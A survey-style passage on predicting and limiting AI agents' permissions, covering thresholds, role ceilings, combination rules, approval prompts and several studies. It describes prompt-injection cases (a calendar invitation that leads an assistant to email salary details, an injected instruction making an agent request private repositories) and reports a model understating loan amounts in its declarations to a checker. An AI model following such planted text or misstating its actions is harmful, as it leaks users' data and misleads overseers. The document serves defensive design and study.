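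Over-grants are also concentrated in fewer permissions than false denials. At the recommended thresholds, `database_read`, `email_read` and `confluence_read` account for 58% of RoBERTa's over-grants. When over-grants are weighted by risk, `database_read` and `email_send_external` account for 51%. False denials are spread almost evenly over 12 of the 15 permissions. Special treatment for a few permissions could therefore prevent many over-grants, but no similar fix exists for false denials.

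Noyan tried this with external email. In a hypothetical hybrid, a fixed allowlist decides on `email_send_external` and RoBERTa decides on the other 14 permissions. The hybrid lowered undershoot from 21% to 18% (interval 12–27%). Precision and macro-F1 each went up by 0.025, to 0.940 and 0.915. Raising RoBERTa's thresholds to 0.8 gave about the same precision but increased undershoot to 27%.

The size of the gain shows how badly RoBERTa handled this permission. Macro-F1 averages 15 permissions, so a rise of 0.025 means that the F1 for external email rose by about 0.37, and it can't have been much above 0.63 before. A company would have to keep the list accurate, and the hybrid would block a legitimate email to a new customer until someone added the address, so its result is best read as what a good list could achieve. The hybrid's undershoot is still 8 points above the standard.

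Nobody has tested whether separate thresholds for the three most over-granted permissions would work as well. Noyan suggests tuning the thresholds for each tier, but a separate threshold for each permission would need many more labelled examples of the rare permissions.

Other predictors also make both kinds of mistake at once. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, had models write rules for which files an agent could read, write or run in 120 terminal tasks. Leading models often left out access the task needed while granting access it didn't, including to sensitive files. More reasoning made each model more consistent in its own type of failure, either granting too much or too little.

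Yan and colleagues conclude that authorisation involves more than choosing between strict and permissive settings. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) goes further, arguing that authority can't be reduced to a single adjustable value. Any imperfect predictor wrongly allows some actions and wrongly blocks others, so finding both errors doesn't show that thresholds are useless. Changing the threshold shifts the balance between these errors, as Noyan's sweep shows, but it can't add information that the score lacks.

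Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the job into two steps. The model first simulates the task and lists all the access it might need. It then checks whether each entry has a basis in the task and whether it exposes anything sensitive. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and fewer attacks succeeded against every model tested. Like Noyan's allowlist, their method changed how the system makes the decision without changing the threshold.

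### Five permissions at 95%

A predictor can look accurate on individual permissions and still fail many tasks. Suppose a task needs five permissions, and the predictor grants each needed permission 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the agent gets all five is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

so 23% of such tasks lack something they need. To give 90% of them all five permissions, the predictor would have to grant each one about 97.9% of the time.

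The errors may not be independent. If the predictor misses all five permissions whenever it misses one, 95% of tasks get everything they need, but only 75% do if it never misses two on the same task. Real predictors probably fall somewhere in between.

If every task in Noyan's test needed three permissions and the errors were independent, RoBERTa's undershoot of 21% would mean it grants each needed permission about 92% of the time. Over-grants add up in the same way. Each task would have 12 unneeded permissions out of 15, and a 2% chance of granting each one would produce at least one over-grant in about 22% of tasks.

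The cost rule also has this weakness because it treats each permission separately. If a repair needs both `jira_read` and `github_read` and the system has already denied the first, granting the second adds risk without making the repair possible. A better rule would compare sets of permissions, but it would need the probability that each set is sufficient, which separate scores for individual permissions don't provide.

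### Who decides what a mistake costs

At a company like TechCorp, the security team would be blamed for a leak and the employees for late work, so each group has reason to prefer a different threshold. The customers in the database would also suffer from a leak, but their losses count towards $G$ only if the company includes them. In Surapani and colleagues' framework, the company sets the policy, provides the credentials and takes operational responsibility, while the user delegates the task. The company could reasonably set a minimum $G$ for each permission and let users raise it if they want to be more careful. Employees are better placed to estimate $D$.

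$G$ is much harder to estimate than $D$ because it depends on rare attacks. If $D = 5$ and $G$ could be from 2 to 200, the single threshold could be from 0.29 to 0.98. Being able to ask a reliable reviewer reduces the problem, because the lower threshold, $A/D$, stays at 0.20 whatever $G$ is. The company can then at least settle which requests to deny, although the upper threshold still ranges from 0.50 to 0.995.

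Davidovich and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what goes into $D$. On the 82 tasks that were still possible under the strict policy, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents rarely gave up early. About 59% of the extra failures were timeouts, and 37% were finished but wrong solutions. The benchmark's tests caught the wrong solutions, but a user without such tests might not notice for some time that a false denial had led to one.

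Successful runs also used 26% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. The researchers ran two of the tasks 100 times with and without the policy, using GPT-5.6 Luna. On one task, the success rate stayed at 84%, but the median cost nearly tripled because the agent built workarounds for what the policy had blocked. The policy was the same for every task, so a predictor's occasional false denials may cost less.

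How the agent learns of a denial probably matters as well. The agents in this experiment learned of each restriction only when an action failed. Parkinson and colleagues argue that an agent should be able to take privilege into account while planning. An agent that knows at the start that it has no database access could plan without it or tell the user immediately, which would reduce $D$.

If nobody sets the costs, the model's own judgement sets them implicitly. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios and asked whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Some scenarios came in pairs that differed mainly in one feature. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points.

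Some of the pairs meant to vary only stakes or reversibility accidentally changed other things too, and several models had quite different figures on the clean pairs. On these, GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes was only 12 points, while Claude Opus 4.8's was 100. There are few scenarios, but the models clearly differ in how heavily they weigh mistakes. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules, they followed them with balanced accuracy of at least 97.3%. A company that uses a model to make these decisions should probably write down how serious each mistake is.

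### What evaluations should count

A permission system can stop every attack by denying everything, so an attack success rate can't show whether its threshold is sensible. Surapani and colleagues argue that evaluations should also measure false denials, the burden on users, delays, compatibility with existing access systems, and whether audit records survive. Counting only successful attacks gives a leaked calendar entry the same weight as an irreversible payment. Surapani and colleagues also argue for measuring how much harm the agent's permissions allowed when an attack succeeded.

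Models with similar overall accuracy can differ in how often they act when they should hold back and how often they hold back when they should act. In Pochampally's test, three computer science students judged whether an agent should act on its own in each scenario, and a majority agreed on an answer for 149 scenarios. Their opinions may differ from both what the task needs and what a particular user would allow. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the majority 58.1% of the time and Qwen 3.6 27B 58.7%. But Sol acted in 54.8% of the cases where the majority would have held back, compared with 38.5% for Qwen. Qwen held back in 26.7% of the cases where the majority would have acted, compared with 19.4% for Sol.

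If acting wrongly is much worse than asking needlessly, Qwen is the better choice of the two, although their overall scores are almost the same. High agreement doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the scenarios, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of 48 matched pairs.

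Evaluations also need to test agents while they work. When Pochampally gave the models tools and had them carry out the tasks, all ten paused to ask less often than they had when judging proposed actions. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A threshold chosen from a model's answers about hypothetical actions may therefore let through many more actions than expected once the agent is working.

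Researchers should measure the burden on users by counting questions per task as well as per decision. If a system makes 15 independent permission decisions per task and asks the user about one in 20, 54% of tasks will still involve at least one question. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests for approval lead to broad "remember my approval" grants. An evaluation that ends before users start choosing that option would miss the resulting over-grants.

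## What to do when the prediction is uncertain

Suppose a predictor gives a 60% chance that repairing a build will require `database_read`, and the threshold for that permission is 80%. The system won't grant the permission on that score, but it has several alternatives to a flat refusal:

| Response | What it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the permission | Over-grants | A false denial whenever the task did need it |
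| Ask a person | Both errors, if the person answers well | An interruption, a delay, and any mistaken approvals |
| Grant a narrower permission | The damage from an over-grant | A false denial if the task needs the part left out |
| Grant it for a short time | How long an over-grant lasts | A false denial if the task overruns |
| Start small and extend on demand | Over-grants of access the task turns out not to need | Failed attempts, and more requests during the task |

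The errors here are by the task-need standard. To compare the responses, take the earlier costs of 20 for an over-grant, 5 for a false denial and 1 for a question. Suppose that a narrower permission opens only the tables with build settings, that these are enough for 80% of the repairs that need the database, and that exposing them unnecessarily costs 2 instead of 20. The narrower permission is useless if the repair doesn't need the database (probability 0.40) or needs another part of it (0.12). Its expected cost is therefore

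$$0.52 \times 2 + 0.12 \times 5 = 1.64$$

Granting access to the whole database would lead to an average loss of 8, and denying it would lead to an average loss of 3. Asking a reviewer who always answers correctly would reduce the average loss to 1, but it would be 5 if the reviewer approves half of all unneeded requests. With an unreliable reviewer, the narrower permission is the best of these choices.

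Combining the responses also works well. If the system grants access to the build settings now and asks about the rest only when the agent gets stuck, the expected cost falls to 1.16 with a reliable reviewer, and only 12% of these repairs lead to a question. These numbers are invented, and the plan works only if somebody has created a permission for only those tables, which TechCorp hasn't done.

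An agent can continue its task after a call is denied. Shi and colleagues' Progent can respond to a blocked call by stopping the agent, asking the user to decide, or returning an error message. Their tests used the error message, which included the reason for the block and an instruction to try other tools or arguments.

Some services make it easy to limit how long access lasts. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can already issue an app a token that expires after an hour and covers only named repositories and permissions. But even a minute is enough time to copy a repository, so a short grant mainly protects against attacks that come after the agent has finished using the access.

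Extending permissions on demand is easier if the system can identify exactly which ones are missing. *AC4A* (2026), an access control system for agents, compares a denied request with the permissions the agent already has and shows the user the difference. If an agent with access to July's calendar tried to read July and August, the user should see only August as missing.

### When no role is clearly best

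If PRISM's router gives no role a probability above the threshold, PRISM grants only the tools that the two most likely roles share, and asks the user to confirm any tool that only one of them includes.

As an invented example, an employee asks an agent to "find out why last night's sales report is wrong". The router gives 0.48 to a software repair role, 0.41 to data analysis and 0.11 to customer support. With a threshold of 0.70, no role is likely enough, so PRISM compares the first two:

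| Permission | Software repair | Data analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `file_read_uploaded` | yes | yes | granted |
| `github_read` | yes | yes | granted |
| `code_execute` | yes | no | ask |
| `pull_request_create` | yes | no | ask |
| `database_read` | no | yes | ask |
| `export_file` | no | yes | ask |

If the report's code has a bug, the user should approve `code_execute` and `pull_request_create` and refuse the other two. If the sales data is wrong, the agent needs `database_read` instead. The agent can start by reading the code while it waits for an answer.

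Now suppose both roles are wrong. A customer emailed to cancel a large order, and that email is the only record of the cancellation. The agent needs `email_read`, which belongs to the customer support role, but PRISM neither grants it nor asks about it. Instead, PRISM asks the user about four permissions that don't help. The agent can't do the task whatever the user answers, and approving all four would add four over-grants.

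The rule can also grant too much, because a tool that two roles share isn't necessarily safe. If both roles included `database_read`, PRISM would grant it without asking. And if three roles had probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, a tool found only in the first two would have just a 67% chance of belonging to the right role. A more careful version would add up the probabilities of all the roles that contain each tool,

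$$q_t = \sum_{z\,:\,t \in m^{(z)}} P(z)$$

and compare $q_t$ with a threshold suited to that tool's risk. In the sales example, `github_read` would score 0.89, `code_execute` 0.48 and `email_read` 0.11. This would prevent the automatic grant of a risky shared tool, but 0.11 would probably still be too low for a question about `email_read`. The agent would have to discover the need and request it.

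In Luo and colleagues' tests, the rule applied in 6.8% of sessions, but they don't report how many of the router's mistakes were among them. If few were, most of the questions were about tasks the router had sorted correctly. They also don't say who answered the questions. Even a perfect router would have raised task success only from 78.2% to 79.0%. Luo and colleagues expect answering these questions to become the main manual work of running the system if new kinds of task make low confidence more common.

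### Narrowing automatically and widening with approval

Progent requires approval for a policy update only if it adds permissions, because an update that just removes them can at worst block something the agent needs. Between one approval and the next, the set of allowed tool calls $A(P)$ can therefore only stay the same or shrink:

$$A(P_0) \supseteq A(P_1) \supseteq A(P_2) \supseteq \cdots$$

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It protects against hidden over-grants but not against false denials. An attacker who fools the model that writes the updates could make it drop a tool the task needs, and restoring the tool would then require approval.

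An update that removes ten tools and adds one also counts as an expansion, since the new policy allows a call that the old one didn't. Progent keeps the old policy in force until someone approves the new one, so the agent keeps access to the ten tools until then. It would be safer to remove the ten tools immediately and ask for approval only for the added one.

In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, no attacks succeeded with human review of each expansion, compared with 1.0% under automatic approval. The researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness instead of studying real users. This reviewer would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject any attempt to add an attacker's address. The reviewer also corrected the policy the model wrote at the start of the task, so the 0% doesn't come from reviewing expansions alone.

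Other attacks in the test targeted the updates themselves, with planted text that told the model to allow the tools the attacker wanted. These succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary attacks. Since the test approved every expansion, the protection must have come largely from the models not following the planted text.

Progent also lets users set different rules for different tools. For example, a user could automatically approve expansions for tools that only read trusted local data and review the rest. The user should then have fewer questions to answer than under the uniform rule, provided they are right about which data to trust.

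### Elastic least privilege

Progent controls when an agent gets more access, but it doesn't encourage the agent to choose a plan that needs less. To encourage such plans, Parkinson and colleagues propose charging for access and showing the price to the agent's planner, the part that chooses its actions. They call this elastic least privilege.

Each agent has a baseline, the authority it holds by default, and an envelope, the most it can hold unless its owner changes the policy. Any authority above the baseline is leased. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9, and the longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so an agent can read a repository's code for up to an hour but write to it for only 20 minutes. Leased access ends when the lease expires, the agent gives it back, or the agent's budget runs out.

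The budget pays for access by the minute. At any moment, the agent's leases cost

$$\rho = s \sum_{g} h_g\, w_g$$

where $w_g$ is the weight of lease $g$. The multiplier $s$ rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions. The factor $h_g$ makes a lease more expensive if the agent has made other requests recently, including refused ones. In the paper's example, the budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units per minute. If a request is within the envelope but the budget can't support it for at least ten minutes, the request goes to the owner.

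Before choosing a tool, the planner can see how much the tool's access would add to the cost. It can also see how much unused access adds, and can return that access early. If the system refuses a request, it gives the reason and any lower-cost alternative.

The paper's main example is another failing build. At minute 40, the agent learns that it would be charged 1.5 units per minute to read the code, and 12 to read and write it. It requests only read access and diagnoses the problem. At minute 46, it adds write access and is charged 14 units per minute instead of 12 because this is its second request. At minute 52, having uploaded the fix, it returns both permissions.

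| Plan | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Read first, add writing at minute 46, return both at minute 52 | 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 | 93 |
| Request both at minute 40, keep them for 20 minutes | 20 × 12 | 240 |

The staged plan costs less than half as much and holds write access for 6 minutes instead of 20. It saves 147 units by waiting to request write access and by returning both permissions early. An agent that requested both permissions at minute 40 and returned them at minute 52 would pay 12 × 12, or 144 units, so returning them early accounts for 96 of the units saved and waiting accounts for only 51. A system without prices could get much of this benefit by ending each grant as soon as the task is finished.

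The surcharge on repeated requests also slightly penalizes the staged plan, which the system is meant to encourage. Without the surcharge, that plan would total 81 units. Parkinson and colleagues include it because an agent under an attacker's control may send many requests in a short time, but it also applies to an honest agent that asks for one permission at a time.

These figures come from a short simulation with parameters that the researchers chose to make the model's behaviour visible. They state that it isn't an empirical result, and no real agent took part. The budget would easily have covered either plan, so nothing in the example would force an agent to choose the one that used fewer units. Earlier schemes gave budgets to people, who had a reason to save because running out could lead to an audit. An AI agent has no such reason. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a planner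 could ignore how many units a plan uses, or save units by failing to finish the task.

A proposed experiment compares four groups of agents: one given no information about privilege, one told to prefer low privilege, one shown the costs of privilege, and one shown the costs and given a budget. If seeing the costs alone changes the agents' choices, the approach would be easy to adopt. If only the budget works, the costs add little to ordinary enforcement.

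The budget limits total access whether or not the planner is attentive, as long as the agent has no other route to the resources. Over an hour, an agent could use at most 600 units of savings and 300 of refill, enough to read at most 15 repositories for the whole hour, or fewer if any multipliers applied. An attacker could still do serious damage within that limit, since copying 15 repositories may take only a few minutes. The limit is therefore most useful where harm grows with time, and Parkinson and colleagues would require separate approval for each irreversible use.

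### How people answer when the system asks

Asking a person helps only if the uncertain cases reach them and they decide well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested both conditions.

Claude Sonnet 5 read the descriptions of 120 tools and classified them by what they could do, such as spend money or delete something. When Yan simulated a rule against one category, the classifier missed 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending classifications with a confidence below 0.6 to the user reduced the misses to 11%, but raised needless interruptions to 7%. The threshold didn't catch most of the misses because the classifier was confident about them.

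Disagreement between repeated runs may be a better warning sign than low confidence. Yan had the classifier label ten difficult tools ten times each. Five of them received different action labels on different runs, and for some of those five, confidence stayed above 0.6 on every run. Asking the user whenever the labels disagree might catch more mistakes, but it requires extra model calls.

For the second step, 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, while the other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks. One group approved every action. For the second group, a model decided which actions to ask about. People in the third group first wrote a rule for each of four categories, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never".

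| | Asked about everything | Model chose when to ask | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved 46.1% of them. So even when a system asks about exactly the right things, people may approve almost half of what the task doesn't need. By the user-consent standard, many of these approvals aren't mistakes. In every group, more than 80% of those asked let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and most people would probably be glad of the call. It's harder to explain why 43% of the people in that group let the agent read their private messages.

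The participants who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions. The group also blocked fewer unrequested actions in total, so the approval rate isn't just due to those who would have refused having already chosen "never". Perhaps people see a question they chose to be asked as part of the plan.

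Only the difference between the first and third groups remained significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited extra people for the third group alone, so assignment wasn't fully random, and no real money or messages were at stake. Still, the group with the most questions blocked the most, which is some evidence that asking less often doesn't by itself make people careful. But eighteen questions is very few compared with a long coding session, where too many questions probably do become a problem.

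*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cites Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 59 papers and 21 production systems. They conclude that current designs leave users with either approval fatigue or too little control over agents.

### What the request should say

A person can't judge a request without knowing what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review, or lack of one, contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever is in the script. Since people mainly report things that went wrong, these counts don't show how often unclear prompts lead to damage.

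Parkinson and colleagues would build the explanation for a request from facts that the credential issuer holds, such as the task the owner assigned, the access requested, and whether the session has already involved untrusted text or private data. Having the agent write the explanation would be simpler, but an attacker who controlled the agent would then control the explanation too. For the failing build, the explanation might be that the agent was asked to repair repository A, can read its code, and is now requesting write access for 20 minutes. The agent's own reason could appear separately, labeled as the agent's.

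*Janus* (2026) describes a system for recording and checking agents' actions, and one of its tests shows the danger of relying on an agent's description. A model processed loan requests and declared the details of each one, and fixed code checked the declaration against the model's lending authority. The code refused all 41 loans declared as exceeding that authority, although a simulated approver had approved them all. But it paid out seven loans whose declarations understated the amount requested. A human reviewer who saw only the declared amounts could have made the same mistake, so the approval request should show the amount in the original application. The system also ties each approval to the exact proposal the approver saw, so a model can't get approval for one loan and use it for another.

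Grouping related requests can reveal a pattern that is hard to see when the owner gets them separately. In another part of Parkinson and colleagues' simulation, an agent is supposed to be summarising public issues, but an injected instruction makes it request one private repository per minute. The budget covers the first eight. The ninth goes to the owner, and the system adds the next 21 to the same request. The owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories during an issue summary, which is far more suspicious than a request for one. But the system had already granted the first eight without asking, and the agent held each for 11 to 18 minutes.

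Grouping could also backfire if a dangerous request ends up among harmless ones and the owner approves the whole list. It's probably best to group requests of the same kind and let the owner answer each one separately. Parkinson and colleagues suggest, but haven't run, a user study comparing grouped requests with explanations to individual prompts. It would measure how often owners approve malicious requests and how long they take to decide.

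### Remembering the answer

A system that doesn't save the user's answers has to prompt for the same decision repeatedly, but one that applies them too broadly turns a single approval into a standing permission. *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for Agent Skills, offers "Allow once", "Allow this session" and "Deny". A session approval keeps the limits of the original request. If the user lets a Skill read one folder for the session, the system stops prompting for that folder but doesn't give the Skill access to any others. The evaluation ran without prompting users, so it doesn't show how people would use these options.

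Generalising from a user's answer is riskier than applying it once. Yan cites tests of a different system, also called Janus, that turns a single decision into a broader rule. In those tests, which used simulated users, a rule that suited one case could fail to suit a later one. Of the 21 designs Michael and Roesner examined, two update the policy from the user's answers and provide no way to prevent or undo the change. Only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

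Commercial products can have the same problem. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026, they found no way within the app to revoke a folder permission they had granted. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones still had it when reopened.

Revoking a permission can also have less effect than the user expects. In *AC4A*, two permissions can cover the same part of a calendar, so an agent may still be able to read October after the user removes the permission for October. Users have to notice such overlaps themselves. A better design would list everything the agent can still reach after each change.

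When the same answer keeps recurring, it sometimes makes sense to change the agent's permanent access. Under elastic least privilege, if the agent has leased the same access in a large enough share of its recent tasks, the system proposes adding it to the baseline, and the owner decides. The system also proposes removing baseline access that the agent hasn't used. Frequent use doesn't show that it's safe for the agent to hold the access all the time. Parkinson and colleagues warn that a series of reasonable additions can gradually give an agent far too much access, so an owner should review the whole baseline before approving another addition.

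## Limits that do not depend on the prediction

A confidence threshold doesn't stop someone who can write part of the task description, because a plausible reason for extra access can raise the score, as with the false line in the bug report. The added text might come from an email, a support ticket, the agent's stored memory or another agent.

A security boundary has to hold against people who are trying to cross it and can try many times. Suppose a manipulated description fools the predictor 2% of the time. If 50 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

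$$1-0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

Surapani and colleagues make the same point about defences that filter out malicious text. A failure rate of a few per cent may be acceptable when it affects the quality of a chatbot's answers, but not when it allows irreversible actions, because the attacker can retry.

Surapani and colleagues also point out a circularity in letting a language model turn the task description into a policy. If the policy restricts the same model that wrote it, a manipulated prompt can gain extra authority through the authorisation process itself. Using a second model to write the policy helps only if that model isn't manipulated by the same text. They suggest asking the user to approve a readable version of the policy, or using pre-approved templates for common tasks.

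Noyan's tests included no manipulated requests, so nobody knows how often such requests would make the classifier grant too many permissions. It seems wise to plan as if someone has already fooled it. Role ceilings and rules against dangerous combinations of permissions don't use the task description, so nothing written in it can change them.

### Where a limit can stop an agent

Several parts of a system can stop an agent from reading a database. The credential issuer controls which passwords, keys and tokens the agent gets. A gateway between the agent and its tools can check each call, and the database can check the credential it receives.

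If the task doesn't need the database, the best way to stop the agent from using it is for the issuer not to give the agent a database credential. Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that doesn't exist in its context, however well it reasons or evades monitoring. A check at the time of use has to work on every call.

This argument assumes that every route to the database goes through the issuer. Parkinson and colleagues consider this the most demanding assumption in their design, because tools often have their own credentials. If a reporting tool logs in to the database with its own password, an agent that can request any report has database access that the issuer never granted.

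The argument also stops applying once the issuer has made a mistake. If a manipulated description raises the confidence for `database_read` above the threshold, the issuer grants the credential and the agent can misuse it. Revoking it takes time, because servers may have cached the token and calls already under way will finish.

Agents also need checks at the time of use, because they can misuse even a correctly issued credential.

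Surapani and colleagues describe six places for these checks, from a guard beside the model to the service that holds the data. In their worked example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The assistant then tries to look up the salary and email it. Whether a check stops the email depends on what it can see:

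| Where the check is | What it sees | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The proposed tool and its arguments | It may not know that the invitation prompted the email, and a subagent may reach the email tool by another route |
| Around the email tool | The recipient | It can block outside addresses, but can't tell this email from one the user wanted |
| At the email service | A valid token and an outside recipient | It has to refuse all outside email or let this one through |
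| In the software that runs the agent's steps | The whole sequence, including the invitation | It misses any call that goes around it |

Checks close to the model have more information about the task but are easier to bypass, so Surapani and colleagues recommend combining several. In their example, the user asked only for a summary of meetings, which requires neither salary records nor permission to send email. The system can therefore refuse both without recognising the invitation as an attack.

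In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock proposes one check in the software that handles tool calls and another on the network. If the agent exploits a bug in the first check and opens its own connection, the network check can still block the destination. The network check can't replace the first because it often can't see what an encrypted request will do. Both checks use the same stored policy, so an error in it could affect both. Cloudflare, which sells network security services, published this as a proposed design, not as a test result.

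### Role ceilings

In Noyan's design, each department has a role ceiling, the fixed set of permissions that its agents can never exceed. Let $R_d$ be the ceiling for department $d$, and let $C(x)$ be the permissions the classifier predicts from the description $x$. The agent gets at most

$$R_d \cap C(x)$$

An attacker who controls $x$ can change $C(x)$, but can't get the agent anything outside $R_d$.

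Silverlock's ceiling is lower. Someone first approves a template that lists what an agent may do in a type of task, such as read three named tables and post to one channel. The system then removes anything that either the person who started the task or the agent service isn't allowed to do, and applies the data owner's rules. An agent working for a junior employee therefore can't read a table that the employee can't. Nothing can raise the ceiling during the task. If the template turns out to be too narrow, its owner can approve a change for future tasks.

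A department's ceiling has to allow all of the department's ordinary work, which limits the protection it gives. On Noyan's severity scale, the ceilings range from 16 for Legal and Compliance to 26 for Engineering and Security, out of a total weight of 31. A manipulated description from an engineer could therefore get an agent permissions worth 84% of the total weight. Ceilings can also be too narrow. Five of the 600 requests in the dataset need a permission outside their department's ceiling.

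### The lethal trifecta

Permissions that are fairly safe separately can be dangerous together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction in the untrusted content, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. This attack doesn't work if any one of the three is missing.

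At TechCorp, `database_read` gives access to private data, `email_read` exposes the agent to untrusted content, and `email_send_external` lets it send data out. Some permissions cover two parts of the trifecta. With `http_request`, an agent can both read an attacker's web page and send data to it, so adding `database_read` completes the trifecta.

A system can forbid the combination without judging the task. Parkinson and colleagues label permissions with the properties $U$ for untrusted input, $S$ for sensitive data, and $X$ for an external channel or the ability to change things. Let $\Pi$ be the properties of every permission the agent has held during the session, and $\pi$ those of the permission it now requests. The system refuses the request if

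$$\{U,S,X\} \subseteq \Pi \cup \pi$$

Properties stay in $\Pi$ after the agent gives up a permission, because the agent may still remember what it read. Subagents inherit these properties, so the agent can't avoid the rule by delegating the last step.

In Parkinson and colleagues' simulation, the hijacked agent that collects private repositories also asks to open a pull request in a public one, which could publish the code. The system refuses at minute 96, while the agent still has access to the private code. It refuses again at minute 125, after that access has ended. A rule based only on the agent's current permissions would not have blocked the second request.

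The rule depends on correct labels. If someone labels a tool as having no external channel when it can send data out, the system will allow the combination it was meant to prevent. The rule also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner approve an exception, or that a trusted process clean the code and pass it to a separate session.

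Silverlock's design also removes permissions as a task proceeds. When an agent requests protected data, the system withholds it until every checkpoint confirms that the new restrictions are in force. Without this delay, an agent doing several things at once could send the data out before the restrictions took effect. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent that has read the company's ledgers can still post a summary to an approved channel, but can't contact the payment processor or the vendor's support desk. Silverlock acknowledges that broad restrictions will block harmless actions along with malicious ones.

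None of this limits how much an agent can piece together from information it is allowed to read. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the work they reviewed that limits the combined information to what the original task requires.

### What each layer removed

Noyan wrote three rules for TechCorp, each of which removes one permission from a risky pair:

| Pair | Permission removed | Exempt departments |
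|---|---|---|
| `database_read` and `http_request` | `http_request` | Data and Analytics |
| `database_read` and `email_send_external` | `email_send_external` | Security, Customer Success, Finance, Data and Analytics |
| `file_read_uploaded` and `http_request` | `http_request` | None |

The exemptions come from TechCorp's written policy. Finance, for example, has to email auditors and vendors. But the exemptions leave a gap, because Finance's ceiling includes the database, external email and uploaded files, which can contain an attacker's text. If the classifier failed, a Finance agent could have all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and none of the rules would remove any of them.

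To compare the layers, Noyan measured how much each one removes from an agent that starts with all 15 permissions. If $G_i$ is the set of permissions granted for request $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight of permission $k$, the share removed over $n$ requests is

$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{31n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k \in G_i} w_k$$

The results for the 100 test requests, using RoBERTa at the recommended thresholds, were:

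| Layers in use | Severity-weighted permissions removed |
|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% |
| Classifier | 84.2% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% |
| Role ceiling, classifier and combination rules | 84.4% |

Noyan concludes that fitting permissions to the task removes about three times as much as fitting them to the role. An agent with all 15 permissions is an easy baseline to improve on. A more realistic baseline is an agent with every permission its department's ceiling allows, and the classifier removed 78.3% of the weight remaining there.

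A bigger problem is that the measure also counts needed permissions that the system removed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%, although its agents couldn't do any of the tasks. The increase from 84.2% to 84.4%, for example, comes from two requests where the ceiling removed a permission that the classifier had granted and the task needed. By the task-need standard, adding the ceiling caused two false denials and prevented no over-grants. The share of tasks without everything they needed rose from 21% to 23%.

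The measure can't distinguish well between good and perfect predictors either. The classifier removed an average weight of 26.11 per request and over-granted 0.53. A perfect predictor would also remove the 0.53, but would restore the needed permissions that the classifier had withheld. Since 21% of requests lacked at least one, and the lowest weight is 1, restoring them would add back at least 0.21. A perfect predictor would therefore score at most

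$$\frac{26.11+0.53-0.21}{31} \approx 85.3\%$$

The classifier came within about one percentage point of this while denying something needed in a fifth of tasks.

The combination rules had no effect on RoBERTa's predictions at any of its six threshold settings, because RoBERTa never predicted a forbidden pair within a department's ceiling. With Haiku at its loosest setting, the rules changed four requests, and in three of them removed something the task needed. Without the exemptions, the rules changed seven of the requests handled by RoBERTa, six of them wrongly, and the share of tasks missing something they needed rose from 23% to 28%.

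Noyan seems right to argue that a backstop should be tested with the earlier layers switched off, since it has nothing to do while they work. The test with the classifier on shows that the rules did no harm to ordinary tasks, but this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rules and the dataset's labels both come from TechCorp's policy and so were likely to agree.

### When the classifier is bypassed

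Noyan then removed the classifier, so that each agent received its department's whole ceiling except for what the combination rules took away. This test used all 600 requests:

| Department | Ceiling weight | Weight after the rules | Reduction | Legitimate tasks newly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6.0%) |
| Security | 26 | 23 | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22.2%) |
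| Data and Analytics | 22 | 19 | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |
| Customer Success | 21 | 21 | 0% | 0 of 120 |
| Finance | 19 | 19 | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Legal and Compliance | 16 | 16 | 0% | 0 of 60 |

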